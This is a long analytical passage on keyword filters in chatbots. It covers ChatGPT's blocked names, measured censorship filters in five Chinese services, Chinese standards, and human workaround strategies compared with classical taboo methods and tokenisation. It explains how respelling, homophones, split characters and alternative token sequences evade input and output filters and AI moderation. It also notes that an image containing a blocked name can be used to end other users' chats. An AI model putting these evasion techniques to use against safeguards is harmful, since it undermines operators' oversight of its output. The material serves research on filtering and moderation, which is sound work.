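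The block also harmed people whom OpenAI may have meant to protect. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complains that for more than a year anyone who asked ChatGPT about him received an error, and that OpenAI had removed him instead of the false story. A Chinese family whose surname became taboo knew which name it had to give up and why, but Turley said OpenAI had never contacted him.

Outsiders could use the filter against other users. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a picture containing a barely legible "David Mayer" could end a chat without the user knowing why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website might use a blocked name to stop ChatGPT from reading its pages.

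The New York Times found the names of Hood, Turley, Zittrain and Faber still blocked in early December 2024. It is unclear whether any still are. A company might choose such a crude method because it cannot correct the underlying data. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that when the privacy group Noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data, only block certain prompts. Noyb later complained about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. ChatGPT continued to answer questions about him but no longer repeated the murder story. Noyb attributed the change to the chatbot's new access to web search and suspected that the data behind the error was still in the model.

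Anyone can now ask OpenAI to keep particular personal information out of ChatGPT's answers, through a formal procedure described in *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*. OpenAI weighs each request against the public interest and freedom of expression. The document doesn't explain how the information is kept out, so an approved request might lead to a name filter or to something more precise.

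### Five Chinese services

Chinese companies have combined training with keyword filters since releasing their first public chatbots. The security company Qihoo 360 presented its internal keyword filter when it launched a model in June 2023. *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, Yu's early comparison of four Chinese models, describes filters on questions and answers that made users restart the conversation when a sensitive word appeared. Researchers could avoid these filters by testing versions of the models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

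To study the filters directly, Ablove and colleagues worked with three experts on information controls in China to write 80 questions on potentially sensitive subjects. They wrote each question in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. From 9 to 16 March 2025, a program typed every query into each service's website five times, starting a new chat each time, for 1,200 attempts per service. The researchers also decrypted the traffic on their own computers and compared what the server had sent with what the page displayed.

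| Service | Queries blocked at least once, out of 240 | Share of blocks at output | What an output block looked like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 79% | The page cut off most of the answer, although the server had sent all of it |
| Kimi | 117 | 53% | An error message replaced the partial answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 62% | An error message replaced the partial answer |
| Qwen | 62 | 26% | An error message replaced the answer |
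| Doubao | 14 | 11% | The answer broke off and ended with a stock refusal |

All five services blocked some questions at input and some answers at output. Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek also blocked some requests after the web search but before the answer, and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before the search results arrived. Nearly a third of Kimi's blocks came after the search, when the user's computer had already received links to relevant websites.

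Every service blocked fewer queries in English than in either Chinese script. At input, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional characters but a largely different set in English. The companies may therefore keep separate English lists and treat the two Chinese scripts as one. Qwen blocked two questions about disputed territory when they were asked in English but usually answered them in Chinese.

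If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at input once, it did so in all five attempts. Output blocking was much less consistent, and only 29 of 349 output-blocked queries were blocked at that stage every time. The 349 must count a query again for each service that blocked it, because there were only 240 queries in all, and Ablove and colleagues elsewhere count 197 different output-blocked queries. The 29 may be a count of different queries, since the separate figures for the services add up to 32. The share of output-blocked queries that a service blocked every time is therefore about 8 per cent, or 15 per cent if the 29 is divided by 197.

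The irregularity may come from the model's answers rather than the filter. The model writes a different answer each time it gets the same question, and a listed word may appear in only some of them. If four out of five answers to a question contained a listed word, a filter that never made a mistake would block five answers in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The questions whose answers are blocked most consistently support this explanation, because they are hard to answer without certain words. "Who is the leader of China?" leads DeepSeek to write "Xi Jinping", and a question about tensions between the United States and China leads Baidu-Chat to discuss the South China Sea.

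Web search may also bring words on the keyword list into an answer. DeepSeek answered 88 per cent of queries when it skipped the search, but only 22 per cent when it completed one. This comparison is not conclusive, because DeepSeek may have searched mainly when a question concerned current politics. Baidu-Chat, by contrast, answered 65 per cent of queries after completing a search and hardly any when it broke off the search.

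The question about China's leader also produced the clearest case of a withdrawn answer. Qwen's server sent the browser a complete English reply that named Xi Jinping as leader and president and mentioned his position in the Communist Party. But the user was left with only a content security warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content". Blocked answers from Qwen and DeepSeek were on average nearly as long as ordinary ones, so the filter often acted when the model had almost finished. Users could sometimes read part of an answer before it disappeared.

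Chinese newspapers print Xi's name every day, so the name itself is not banned. If the name triggered the block, it was as a sign that the answer might contain something the company could not risk. Blocking Qwen's harmless answer was probably a false alarm, meaning that the text was in P but not in L in the notation used earlier.

The experiments suggest that the services match keywords, at least at input. For every query blocked at input, Ablove and colleagues found a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own, and small changes of spelling or wording eventually got every blocked query past the filters. But a classifier might also react to a phrase on its own, so the tests do not rule one out. The input and output keyword lists seem to overlap. "Great Firewall", the name for China's system for blocking foreign websites, came up in tests of Kimi's output filter and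 also triggered its input filter.

### What the Chinese standards require

Chinese standards recommend a library of at least 10,000 keywords, but they do not require online chat services to check every answer against it. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives the figure in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The library has to cover 17 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism, and should have at least 200 keywords each. The other nine are kinds of discrimination and should have at least 100 each. These minimums add up to 2,500, so a company can choose which risks the other 7,500 keywords address. The company should update the library at least once a week.

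In this document, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. All these numbers are stated with "should", so a company that falls short of them can still pass the overall safety assessment.

TC260 requires companies to filter their training data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. They must also use keywords and other means to detect forbidden input from users, and take measures such as suspending the service after three such inputs in a row or five in one day. To assess outputs, the company asks the model at least 1,000 test questions and checks the answers with keywords, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must pass. This assessment tests a sample of answers and does not filter live conversations.

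The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the minimum of 10,000 keywords but places it in an appendix "for reference", under preparations for the safety assessment. The main text mentions keywords as a way to filter training data and to check what users type. It requires a keyword check or similar technology on generated text only for models that run on the user's device, such as a phone. Companies must update these keywords regularly whenever the device is online.

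The five services that Ablove and colleagues tested in March 2025 thus filtered their answers even though the 2024 document did not explicitly require it. They probably did so because the Chinese government's interim rules on generative AI prohibit services from generating content that may harm national security or that other laws forbid. An output filter is a company's last chance to stop such content.

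Output filters cannot help a company reach the 90 per cent pass rate, because both documents apply it to the model's text before any further processing. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture. Neither document limits how often a keyword filter may block acceptable text.

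## Do real workarounds fall under the three methods?

To test whether the three methods cover real workarounds, one needs to know which workarounds people use and how often. The best figures come not from chatbots but from Chinese social media and online reviews, where people write the text themselves. How many of the workarounds fall under the three methods varies greatly with what people are trying to hide and how strictly one defines substitution.

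### Coded names

Users of Chinese social media invent aliases for well-known people. *Be Appropriate and Funny* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2014) calls these aliases morphs, a term from an earlier study by Huang and others, and sorts 548 randomly selected ones by how people made them. The numbers below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| How the alias works | Names | Example |
|---|---|---|
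| Reputation or a public event | 143 (26%) | Barack Obama: "Staring at the Sea" (观海), from calligraphy he received in China |
| Appearance or character | 113 (21%) | Kim Il Sung: "Fat Kim" (金胖子) |
| Meaning of a character in the name | 111 (20%) | Kim Il Sung: "Kim Sun" (金太阳), because 日 in his name means "sun" |
| Similar sound | 70 (13%) | Nicolas Sarkozy: "Silly Polite" (傻客气) |
| Nickname | 68 (12%) | Jiang Zemin: "Old Jiang" (老江) |
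| Historical figure | 21 (4%) | Bo Xilai: "King Who Conquers the West" (平西王) |
| Translation | 18 (3%) | Bush: "shrub" (树丛) |
| Splitting a character | 4 (1%) | Hu Jintao: "Old Moon" (古月), the two halves of his surname 胡 |

"Kim Sun" works like the *guo* that Han officials wrote in place of *bang*, since both replace a character with a word of the same meaning. "Staring at the Sea" is different, because it is unrelated to the characters of Obama's Chinese name.

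Under the definition used so far, a substitute only has to stand in the forbidden word's place. All the aliases except the four split characters (99 per cent) meet this definition, but almost any alias would, because the substitute doesn't have to be related to the forbidden word. If it must also resemble that word in sound, shape or meaning, as most of the classical substitutes did, only 181 aliases (33 per cent) qualify.

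Courtesy names are a loose classical precedent for some of the other aliases. A man already had his courtesy name when a historian needed it, whereas social media users made up their aliases and had to hope that readers would understand, as Sima Qian did when he avoided his father's name. Readers often didn't understand them. Zhang and colleagues showed nine native speakers 187 aliases that people had invented for public figures. On average, the speakers understood about 76 per cent, and only 64 aliases were understood by all nine.

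Most of the 548 aliases were probably not attempts to get past a filter. Zhang and colleagues attribute only 36 of them (6.6 per cent) to avoiding censorship alone, compared with 26 per cent to humour or vividness and 25 per cent to a mixture of motives. They do not sort the 36 by method, so it is unclear which methods the most relevant group used.

### Coded reviews

Wan, Li and Huang (2026) collected 900 Chinese reviews from Google Maps whose writers had disguised part of their meaning. Many of the writers hid a complaint about an American restaurant or hotel in a review that looked friendly or neutral. The paper's title, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, gives an example. *Bu hao chi* (不好吃) means "not tasty". Spoken quickly, it sounds like *bao chi* (报吃), literally "newspaper eat", which the reviewer wrote in English. This one expression combines a contraction, a change of characters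 and a translation.

A review could contain several kinds of disguise, so the 900 reviews received 961 labels. Of these, 625 were for characters that sounded like the intended ones, such as *chaoji* (炒鸡), "fried chicken", for *chaoji* (超级), "super". Another 200 were for letters or phonetic symbols, 48 for emoji, 34 for similar shapes and seven for other languages. The remaining 47 were for "ciphers", sentences that looked like nonsense and that Wan and colleagues did not decode.

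Sound therefore accounts for 86 per cent of the labels, compared with 13 per cent of the aliases. Part of the gap is probably because an alias for a politician can allude to the person's face, career or reputation, while a phrase like "not tasty" has none of these.

Wan and colleagues' search method also favoured workarounds based on sound. They first read 5,391 restaurant reviews one by one and found only 19 with coded language (0.35 per cent). To find more, they searched a larger collection for expressions they already knew, and later for the entries in a dictionary of homophones from Chinese social media. The final collection is also repetitive, with only 184 different coded expressions.

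Wan and colleagues counted only text that a reader had to decode, so their data exclude ordinary synonyms, such as a milder word used in place of a harsh one. According to Bian, near-synonyms were the most common way to avoid a tabooed character. They may be common in modern workarounds too, but they are hard to notice in both cases.

### Missing strokes and blanks

The usual modern example of stroke omission is 目田 for *ziyou* (自由), "freedom". Removing the top stroke of 自 gives 目, "eye", and cutting off the tip of the vertical stroke in 由 gives 田, "field". "Eye field" makes no sense as a phrase, but Chinese readers can recognize 自由 in it.

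The best-known modern case of stroke omission, typing 目田 for 自由 ("freedom"), counts as a substitution under the rule applied earlier to the surname Jin, which a family had cut down from Liu. A keyboard offers only characters that already exist, so the typist produces two complete characters, whereas a Tang carver who left a stroke out of *shi* (世) produced an incomplete one.

Moving it to the other column would change the totals little. Wan and colleagues have only 34 labels for similar shapes, and their example in that class is a split character, 口乞 for *chi* (吃), "eat". Zhang and colleagues have no class for missing strokes.

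*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists eight types of disguise, one of which is dropping a component of a character. In its harmless example, a sentence about a pond, *chi* (池, "pond") loses its left side and becomes *ye* (也, "also"). The other types are split characters, traditional characters, the first letters of the romanised syllables (pinyin), full pinyin, homophones, reordered characters and emoji. Yang and colleagues generated about 2,500 examples of each type by computer, so their collection cannot be used to estimate how often people use any of them.

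It does suggest why sound might be popular. Four annotators rated how easily they could read the altered sentences, from 1 to 5. Homophones scored 4.2 on average, look-alikes 3.7 and split characters 3.5. Yang and colleagues then asked nine language models from 2024 and early 2025 to find the offensive sentences. With instructions in Chinese, eight of the nine detected fewer of the sentences with homophones than of any other type. Homophones were thus easy to read and hard for those models to detect, which is reason enough for people to prefer them even if they know no Tang history.

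None of these Chinese studies has a category for blanks, perhaps because of their definitions, since a blank contains nothing to decode. A writer who puts "a certain person" where everyone expects a particular name has avoided the name, but a researcher looking for codes would probably overlook the sentence. TikTok users do something like blanking. In the strategy that erynn young's *@lgosp3@k* lists as "censoring", they cover part of a text, a sound or an image so that a filter no longer recognises it. The empty frame in the *Book of the Southern Qi* covered a name in much the same way, though there was no filter to evade.

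### English

There is less evidence on English. *Algospeak* is a popular name for the spellings and code words people use on social media because they expect an algorithm to hide or remove the ordinary ones. According to *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), news reports first drew researchers' attention to it, and an early study collected 70 examples in interviews with content creators. Interviews can show which forms creators remember, but not how often people use them.

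*Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) gives several examples, including "yt" for "white" and "alphabet mafia" for the LGBTQ community. "Yt" preserves the sound of the word, and "alphabet mafia" is a joke about the letters in the abbreviation. According to an interview published by the University of Illinois, some people also replace "white" with the emoji for a tooth or another white object, so the reader has to work out that the emoji refers to the object's color.

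Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, drew up the broadest scheme, with 11 classes and 33 subclasses. They annotated 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, and found coded wording in 44.8 per cent. The sample doesn't represent ordinary posts, because they deliberately included many containing words that often occur in coded language. Their classes may overlap, since one expression can combine several techniques.

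The next table sorts the results by the three methods. "Close" substitutes resemble the forbidden word in sound, shape or meaning. "Loose" substitutes depend instead on a nickname, an allusion, a description, a convention or another language. The figures are numbers of examples for the first three studies and numbers of types for the last two.

| Study | Total | Close substitution | Loose substitution | Omission within a character or word | Blanking | None of these, or mixed |
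|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, aliases | 548 | 181 (33%) | 363 (66%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (1%) |
| Wan and colleagues, labels | 961 | 873 (91%) | 7 (1%) | Not counted separately | 0 | 81 (8%) |
| Guo and colleagues, posts | 500 | 500 (100%) | 0 | Not counted separately | 0 | 0 |
| Yang and colleagues, types | 8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Firoozfar and colleagues, types | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

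The third row comes from *Lost in Pronunciation*, for which Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 comments from the Chinese platform RedNote. They looked only for replacements based on sound, so the perfect score is meaningless as a test of coverage. Of the 500 comments, 352 used other characters, 87 used letters, 32 used digits and 29 used a mixture.

Some of the sorting is debatable. Pinyin initials replace characters with letters but also drop most of each syllable. Yang's row lists them under omission, but Wan and colleagues include them among the 200 labels for letters and phonetic symbols. The 81 labels in the last column of Wan's row are 47 for ciphers and 34 for similar shapes, a category that includes both look-alikes and split characters. The last column of Firoozfar's row contains altered spellings, newly coined words, indirect description and formal codes such as ROT13,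 which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet.

None of these uncertainties changes the main result. Substitution accounts for nearly all workarounds under the loose definition and between a third and nine tenths under the strict one. Omission is rare wherever it can be counted, and blanking is absent. Bian ranked stroke omission second among the classical methods, so the workarounds do not follow the classical ranking.

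### Filters on what a model writes

All these examples come from people writing their own texts, whereas a chatbot user asks a question and the model chooses the words of the answer. Ablove and colleagues found that changing individual words was enough to evade every filter they tested. It remains unclear how often users rely on such changes and whether they prefer another method.

Memorised text can get past a filter against copying even when nobody is trying to evade it. A model can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them, which may expose private information or infringe copyright. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022), Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that stopped a model from reproducing such passages word for word. Whenever the next token would have completed a forbidden sequence, the model had to choose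 a different one. The filter worked as designed, but the model still revealed memorised text in slightly altered form. Small changes to the prompt's style made this easy, and it sometimes happened with the original prompt too.

In that experiment, the filter forced the substitutions. When it blocked a token, the model used the next best one and continued. A near-copy could therefore resemble a Han official's careful avoidance of a taboo name, even though nobody had meant to avoid a word.

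The 500 comments that Guo and colleagues collected also show that people can produce the same kinds of change with or without a filter in mind. Half of the comments were offensive, and users had often disguised these on purpose. The changes in the inoffensive half came mostly from wordplay and typing errors. Characters were replaced with similar-sounding ones in 169 of the 250 offensive comments and 183 of the inoffensive ones. Guo and colleagues chose the comments to fit their four classes, so this similarity may not hold on the platform as a whole.

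### Every change is an edit

Real workarounds should fit the three methods well, because the methods cover two of the four basic ways to edit a text. To a computer, a text is a string, a sequence of characters, and replacing, deleting, inserting and reordering characters can turn any string into any other. Getting a blocked text past an exact-match filter takes at least one such edit to the listed word. Substitution is replacement, and omission and blanking are both forms of deletion.

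A small calculation shows how much this is worth. Suppose the blocklist contains "pear", and someone makes one change using only the 26 lower-case letters:

| Change | Different results without "pear" |
|---|---|
| Replace one letter | 4 × 25 = 100 |
| Delete one letter | 4 |
| Insert one letter | 74 |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 3 |
| Total | 181 |

Adding one letter to "pear" gives 126 different strings, but 52 of them, such as "spear" and "pears", still contain "pear", so the filter blocks them. Replacement and deletion account for 104 of the 181 remaining strings, or 57 per cent. If people picked from these strings at random, a scheme with these two operations would cover more than half of their choices.

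Most of the 181 strings would puzzle a reader, so users look for the few that remain legible rather than picking at random. But the calculation still gives a baseline, and 60 per cent coverage of single-letter changes would be no better than chance.

For whole words, the baseline is higher still. If "round fruit", "p-e-a-r" or a picture of a pear appears in place of "pear", it can always be called a substitution. Even an insertion or a swap counts as one, because the altered word replaces the original. This explains most of Zhang's 99 per cent, since an alias is by definition another name for a person and so almost inevitably replaces the original name.

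Only the more specific claims can be proved wrong. The counts show many homophones, many allusions and very few damaged characters, whereas the Chinese record might have suggested many near-synonyms, a good number of damaged characters and some blanks. The way researchers searched may explain the shortage of synonyms and blanks, but not the shortage of damaged characters, which are easy to spot.

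### Outside the three methods

Adamek's longer list covers more workarounds because it also includes splitting, joining, inserting and reversing characters, all of which have modern counterparts. Users split *hao* (好), "good", into 女子, "woman" and "child". *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes joined letters in English, where "rn" can become "m", and inserted characters, such as asterisks in "Hello". Yang and colleagues include reordered characters among their eight types.

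The argument about edits makes this match less impressive. The additions are the operations that the three methods left out, and Adamek's 25 procedures cover almost everything one can do to a written sign, so a modern match is to be expected. The longer list is still useful as a checklist, because all of its entries come from things that people actually did.

A more basic difference is whether a description refers to the character or to the person named. Chinese writers who called *yan* (炎) "two fires" were describing the character, so a reader could reconstruct it. People who called Obama "Staring at the Sea" were referring to the man, and readers could identify him without thinking of the characters in his name. Writers observing the naming taboo could still mean the same word, and they usually wanted to preserve the wording of a classic or a record. Someone avoiding a filter can give up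 the wording as long as they keep the meaning.

Some workarounds have no single place in the sentence where the forbidden word would have stood. Firoozfar and colleagues call one of their classes *semantic circumlocution*, in which the writer describes or implies something, as satire often does, and the reader infers it from context and shared knowledge. A text can describe a round, green fruit that narrows towards the stalk without using the word "pear". The information may be spread over several sentences, none of which would look suspicious by itself.

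The available counts probably miss many such cases. Firoozfar and colleagues asked their annotators to mark the shortest continuous stretch of text that carried the coded meaning, and Wan and colleagues also marked particular stretches. Marking stretches works much better for a replaced word than for a hint that builds up over a paragraph. Other techniques go beyond text. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) examines how TikTok users spread a message across several media, which no scheme for written characters can describe.

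Plain speech is also easy to overlook. For *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) had three annotators read 2,000 English and Chinese messages from existing collections. They judged 1,476 to be toxic, meaning abusive, pornographic or malicious advertising, but thought only 121 of these (8 per cent) had been deliberately altered to get past a filter, so most of the writers either expected no filter or did not care.

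Workarounds also age differently from taboo substitutes. A substitute for an emperor's name became more useful as more people learned it, and a Han official needed a fixed list of substitutes. But a popular workaround may end up on the blocklist, and an operator can soon block a fixed list of workarounds. Zhang and colleagues note that new aliases appear as censors discover and block the old ones, and Young argues that TikTok users do better with changeable tactics than with lasting words.

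An incomplete scheme can make detection worse. Firoozfar and colleagues asked three language models to find the coded posts in their collection, first without any list of techniques and then with one of several lists in the instructions. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses coded posts or flags ordinary ones. With the eight classes from Zhang and colleagues, the score dropped from 0.771 to 0.752 for GPT-5.4, from 0.816 to 0.776 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.790 to 0.764 for DeepSeek V4. All three models did better with the new list of 11 classes than with no list. Zhang's classes were at a disadvantage because they describe Chinese names and the posts were in English. But the three classical methods are fewer and further from modern English, and a model that relied on them might overlook whatever they leave out.

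## Where does the comparison between characters and tokens break down?

A Tang copyist could leave out a stroke because he drew each character stroke by stroke. A language model writes tokens, which have no strokes, and an output filter compares code points or bytes. In encoded text, a character with a missing stroke is a different character, and a blank is also a character, so only substitution works much as it did on paper.

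### How a tokeniser builds its vocabulary

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. Most developers build theirs with byte-pair encoding, which the Digital Orientalist's *To Merge or Not to Merge* (2025) explains with the word "hello". The procedure starts with small units, such as single letters, and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large collection of text into a new unit. "Hello" begins as five letters. After a few merges it might be "he", "l" and "lo", then "hel" and "lo", and finally a single token if the word is common enough.

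Developers choose the number of merges in advance. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens: 256 single bytes, 50,000 tokens produced by merges, and a special token for the end of a text. Common words usually get their own token, while rarer ones remain in pieces. The pieces need not be meaningful. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), a study of whether models can spell their own tokens, mentions the tokens "somew" and "immedi".

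A tokeniser that starts from bytes can handle any Unicode character, even one that never appeared in its training text. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text as bytes, needs one byte for an English letter and three for most Chinese characters. Whether those three bytes merge into one token depends on how common the character was in the training text. Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, ran 4,895 Chinese characters through three tokenisers. GPT-4's needed more than one token for 89 per cent of them, Llama 3's for 64 per cent and GPT-4o's for 57 per cent.

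GPT-4, for example, writes *cha* (茶), "tea", as tokens 91994 and 114. Token 91994 holds two of the character's three bytes and can't be displayed by itself. If token 236 follows it instead of 114, the result is *jing* (茎), "stem". In GPT-4o, "tea" is the single token 74914, and in Llama 3 it is 108104. These numbers are only positions in a list. A model learns how each token is used, but the number doesn't indicate how a character looks or sounds.

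A token can also combine parts of different words, because Chinese has no spaces between words to stop the merging. The Digital Orientalist gives the example of a sentence ending in 的事物, where 的 is a grammatical particle and *shiwu* (事物) means "things". Llama's tokenisers split this into 的事 and 物, so the word for "things" has no token of its own in that sentence.

### One missing stroke, two code points

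Unicode has separate code points for *xuan* (玄), "dark", and its Qing taboo form, which omits the last stroke. The Unicode Consortium's *CJK Unified Ideographs*, the chart of the main Chinese block, covers 4E00 to 9FFF, including 玄 at 7384. Lunde (2024), in *Unihan Database Property “kStrange”*, a list of 774 unusual characters, gives 𤣥 at 248E5 as an incomplete form of 玄. The next table compares both forms with *yu* (玉), "jade", an unrelated character. Code points and bytes are in hexadecimal (base 16, with the letters A to F as extra digits).

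| Character | Code point | The same number in decimal | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 玄, "dark" | U+7384 | 29,572 | E7 8E 84 |
| 𤣥, "dark" without its last stroke | U+248E5 | 149,733 | F0 A4 A3 A5 |
| 玉, "jade" | U+7389 | 29,577 | E7 8E 89 |

The code point determines the bytes by a fixed rule. In binary, 7384 is 0111001110000100. UTF-8 splits these 16 digits into groups of four, six and six, then puts 1110 before the first group and 10 before each of the others. This gives 11100111, 10001110 and 10000100, or E7 8E 84. Code points above FFFF, such as 248E5, take four bytes.

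A reader sees 玄 ("dark") and 𤣥 as nearly the same character, but they share no bytes in UTF-8, whereas 玄 and 玉 ("jade") share two of their three. A filter searching for 玄 therefore misses 𤣥 unless it has a table that links the two. In encoded text, omitting a stroke means replacing one character with another, as in 目田 for 自由 ("freedom"), although 𤣥 is a genuine taboo form.

Lunde's list also has incomplete forms of both characters in the Yongzheng emperor's name (胤禛), of *hong* (弘) from the Qianlong emperor's name, and of *shi* (世) from the Tang emperor Taizong's. It records shapes regardless of origin, so it also includes 乒, the "ping" in the Chinese word for ping-pong, as an incomplete form of *bing* (兵), "soldier".

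Encoding can also remove the evidence that a stroke was omitted. A technical note from CMEX, a Taiwanese organisation that works on encoding Chinese characters, discusses taboo forms in an old dictionary's seal script, an ancient style of writing. The editors restored the missing strokes in ten characters, including 玄, before encoding them. A program searching the encoded dictionary will find 玄, but the text will not show that a Qing printer left out a stroke to observe the taboo. An incomplete form that has no code point can appear only as a picture or a description.

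Code points preserve some information about how characters are built, because Unicode's designers arranged Chinese characters by radical, the component under which dictionaries list them. Haslett found that two randomly chosen characters share a semantic radical, one that hints at the meaning, about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for characters that begin with the same two bytes. Models learn this pattern and rely on it too much. In GPT-4o, the characters for "camel" (骆) and "tailbone" (骶) begin with the same token, although one has the horse radical and the other the bone radical. When Haslett asked whether two characters had the same radical, GPT-4o and Llama 3 were more likely to answer yes if the characters shared only a first token than if they shared only a radical.

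The difference between how people and models process characters also affects content moderation. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered Chinese texts by splitting characters into components or replacing them with similar-looking signs from other scripts. Two annotators saw 572 altered characters without context and named the original in 99.13 per cent of their answers, partly because the researchers had kept only alterations they considered readable. Twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the texts were harmful. When a model had judged the original text correctly, it misjudged the altered version 24.3 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy fell by only 5 points because the models also correctly judged some altered texts whose originals they had misjudged. Some of the new errors were therefore probably due to the models' inconsistency rather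 than to the altered characters.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also showed the models pictures of a smaller, balanced set of texts. With signs from other scripts, the models kept 76 per cent of their correct judgments when given text and 81 per cent when given pictures. With split characters, the share fell from 84 per cent for text to 78 per cent for pictures. A picture gives the model the shape of a character, but the model still has to read it correctly. Only ten of the twelve models could take pictures, so the figures for text and pictures are not strictly comparable.

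### What do models know about letters and strokes?

A token's number reveals nothing about its spelling, so tokenisation makes spelling harder for a model to learn, but the model can still learn it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a vocabulary is finite, so a table could in principle record the letters of every token. If a tokeniser split "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model could look up one *r* in the first token and two in the second, and add them.

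In *EXECUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) tested how much open models from 2024 had learned about the characters in words. Llama 3.3 spelled English words correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, but it succeeded only 13.5 per cent of the time at inserting a letter after every occurrence of another letter, and 12.7 per cent of the time at swapping two letters. When Edman and colleagues replaced the Latin letters in the English words with Amharic characters, the scores on both tasks rose to about 98 per cent. The model received the Amharic characters as separate bytes, but splitting ordinary English into bytes did not help nearly as much. Edman and colleagues think that familiar words interfere, because models tend to write real words even when the task calls for nonsense.

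The same models did much worse with the parts of Chinese characters. *Wan* (晚), "evening", for example, consists of 日, "sun", and 免, "avoid". The eleven models correctly split 0 to 16.4 per cent of characters into radicals, and correctly combined radicals into a character in 0.8 to 22.8 per cent of cases. When asked only whether a character contained a given radical, they were right 55 to 81 per cent of the time. Edman and colleagues did not run a full test on strokes because the first results were very poor.

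Models handle sound much better. *Phun-Bench* (2026) tested models and people on the pronunciation of 5,345 characters that have only one reading, and the models generally did better than the people. Yang and colleagues had found that homophones were the hardest disguise for most models to detect, but detection is a different task. A model may give the correct pronunciation of every character in a sentence and still fail to detect that one of them stands for another word.

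Giving a model structural information directly can improve its results on rare characters. *CNM-BERT* (2026) describes a model that is given each character's components and their arrangement. For characters missing from its vocabulary, it scored 9.8 points higher on structure and 7.7 points higher on radicals than ChineseBERT, an earlier model that uses shape and pronunciation.

Similar information helps models with some tasks involving English letters. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), adding each token's spelling to the model's internal representation improved letter counting by 14.8 per cent, but when asked to write a word backwards, the model still wrote it forwards.

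Researchers disagree about how much of language models' weakness in spelling comes from tokens. *CharBench* (2025) found that errors in counting a letter depended more on how often it occurred than on how the tokeniser had split the word. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained comparable models on tokens and on single bytes, then tested them on CUTE, an English test of spelling and changes to words. The largest token model scored 80.8 per cent, while a byte model with about a fifteenth of its parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, scored 99.2 per cent. Byte models do more computation on the same text, which may account for part of their lead, but the size of the gap suggests that tokens are the main obstacle. The results are compatible, because *CharBench* compares different ways of splitting words into tokens, and a model that has no access to the letters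 inside its tokens may do equally badly with all of them.

Newer models can largely overcome the problem by spelling words out while they reason. In one *SubTokenTest* task (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026), models had to work out a final text from a record of keystrokes that included deletions. GPT-4 never succeeded, while GPT-5 always did. In the reverse task, turning a text into keystrokes, GPT-4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5 99 per cent. Across both tasks, GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per answer, compared with 22 for GPT-4.

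### Banning a token

Some developers try to keep a word out of a model's answer by banning its token before the model can choose it. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*. The developer can add a number *b*, called a bias, to the score of any token. The chance that the model writes token *i* is then

p_i = exp(z_i + b_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j + b_j),

where exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary contained only three fruits:

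| Token | Score *z* | Chance with no bias | With −1 on "pear" | With −100 on "pear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pear" | 2 | 67% | 42% | practically 0 |
| "plum" | 1 | 24% | 42% | 73% |
| "fig" | 0 | 9% | 16% | 27% |

A bias of −100 effectively removes a token, but the model may still be able to write the word with other tokens. "Peach" has four gaps between its letters, and a tokeniser can cut or not cut at each one, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide the word. The vocabulary may lack some of the pieces, such as "eac", so 16 is an upper limit. A word of *n* letters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions.

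| First piece | Number of divisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | 8 | p + each |
| pe | 4 | pe + ach |
| pea | 2 | pea + ch |
| peac | 1 | peac + h |
| peach | 1 | peach |

Banning the token "peach" removes only one of the 16. To remove them all, the developer would have to ban all five first pieces, which would also stop the model from using those tokens in "peacock", "people" or "pen". Even this would miss tokens such as "Peach" and " peach", because tokenisers usually have separate tokens for capitalised words and for words with a space in front.

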